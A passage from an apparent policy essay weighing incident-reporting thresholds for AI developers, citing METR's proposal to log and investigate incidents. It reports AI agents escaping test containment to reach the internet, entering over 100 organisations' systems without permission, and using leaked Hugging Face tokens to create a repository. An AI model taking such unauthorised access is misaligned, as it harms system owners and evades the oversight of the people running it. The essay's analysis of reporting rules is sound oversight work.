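Narrow definitions keep a small office from receiving reports it cannot use. Anthropic's scan flagged 9.2 million records and confirmed four intrusions. If a law required developers to report every suspicious event, those four would be hard to find. High thresholds may also encourage developers to be open about events that fall below them. METR writes that, while drafting its report on OpenAI, it was aware that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outside investigators again. Similarly, developers might search their old records less thoroughly if each discovery brought a penalty.

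The objection to the California and EU thresholds is that the useful warnings came from events that injured nobody. The agent that reached the internet in May, the alert in June and the overloaded server in July would all have fallen below California's threshold, and probably the EU's. So would the enthusiastic emails Sam Altman received in March 2025, months before anyone had counted the users who were hospitalised. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, treats unauthorised access as harm in itself. That label is AI-generated and not an official view, but most server owners would agree with it.

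A lower threshold would not have fixed what went wrong inside OpenAI. Its on-call staff saw the June alert, knew which test had caused it and let the test continue. An official in Sacramento reading a one-page summary would probably not have judged it better. METR's proposal, as The Decoder describes it, addresses this problem more directly. Companies would log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. With such a log, the people handling the July outage could have found the May observation and the June alert together.

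The case for a lower threshold is stronger for notifying the people affected. A rule could require notice whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, whatever the damage. The developer would only have to establish whether its agent had entered the system, not estimate the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's total of more than 100 organisations suggests the number of notices would be manageable.

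Such a rule might even have helped Hugging Face before the attack. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents created a repository on the platform using Hugging Face users' access tokens, which had leaked onto the internet. OpenAI has found no connection between this incident and the July attack, and may not have known about the incident at the time. But if OpenAI had told Hugging Face in June, the investigators would have had at least one developer to ask when an unidentified agent appeared in July.

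Australia may be the first of these governments to decide the question after such a case. It plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome. Services Australia rated its own breach as low impact, so a law that required notice only of serious harm would probably have left OpenAI free to decide when to send its email.
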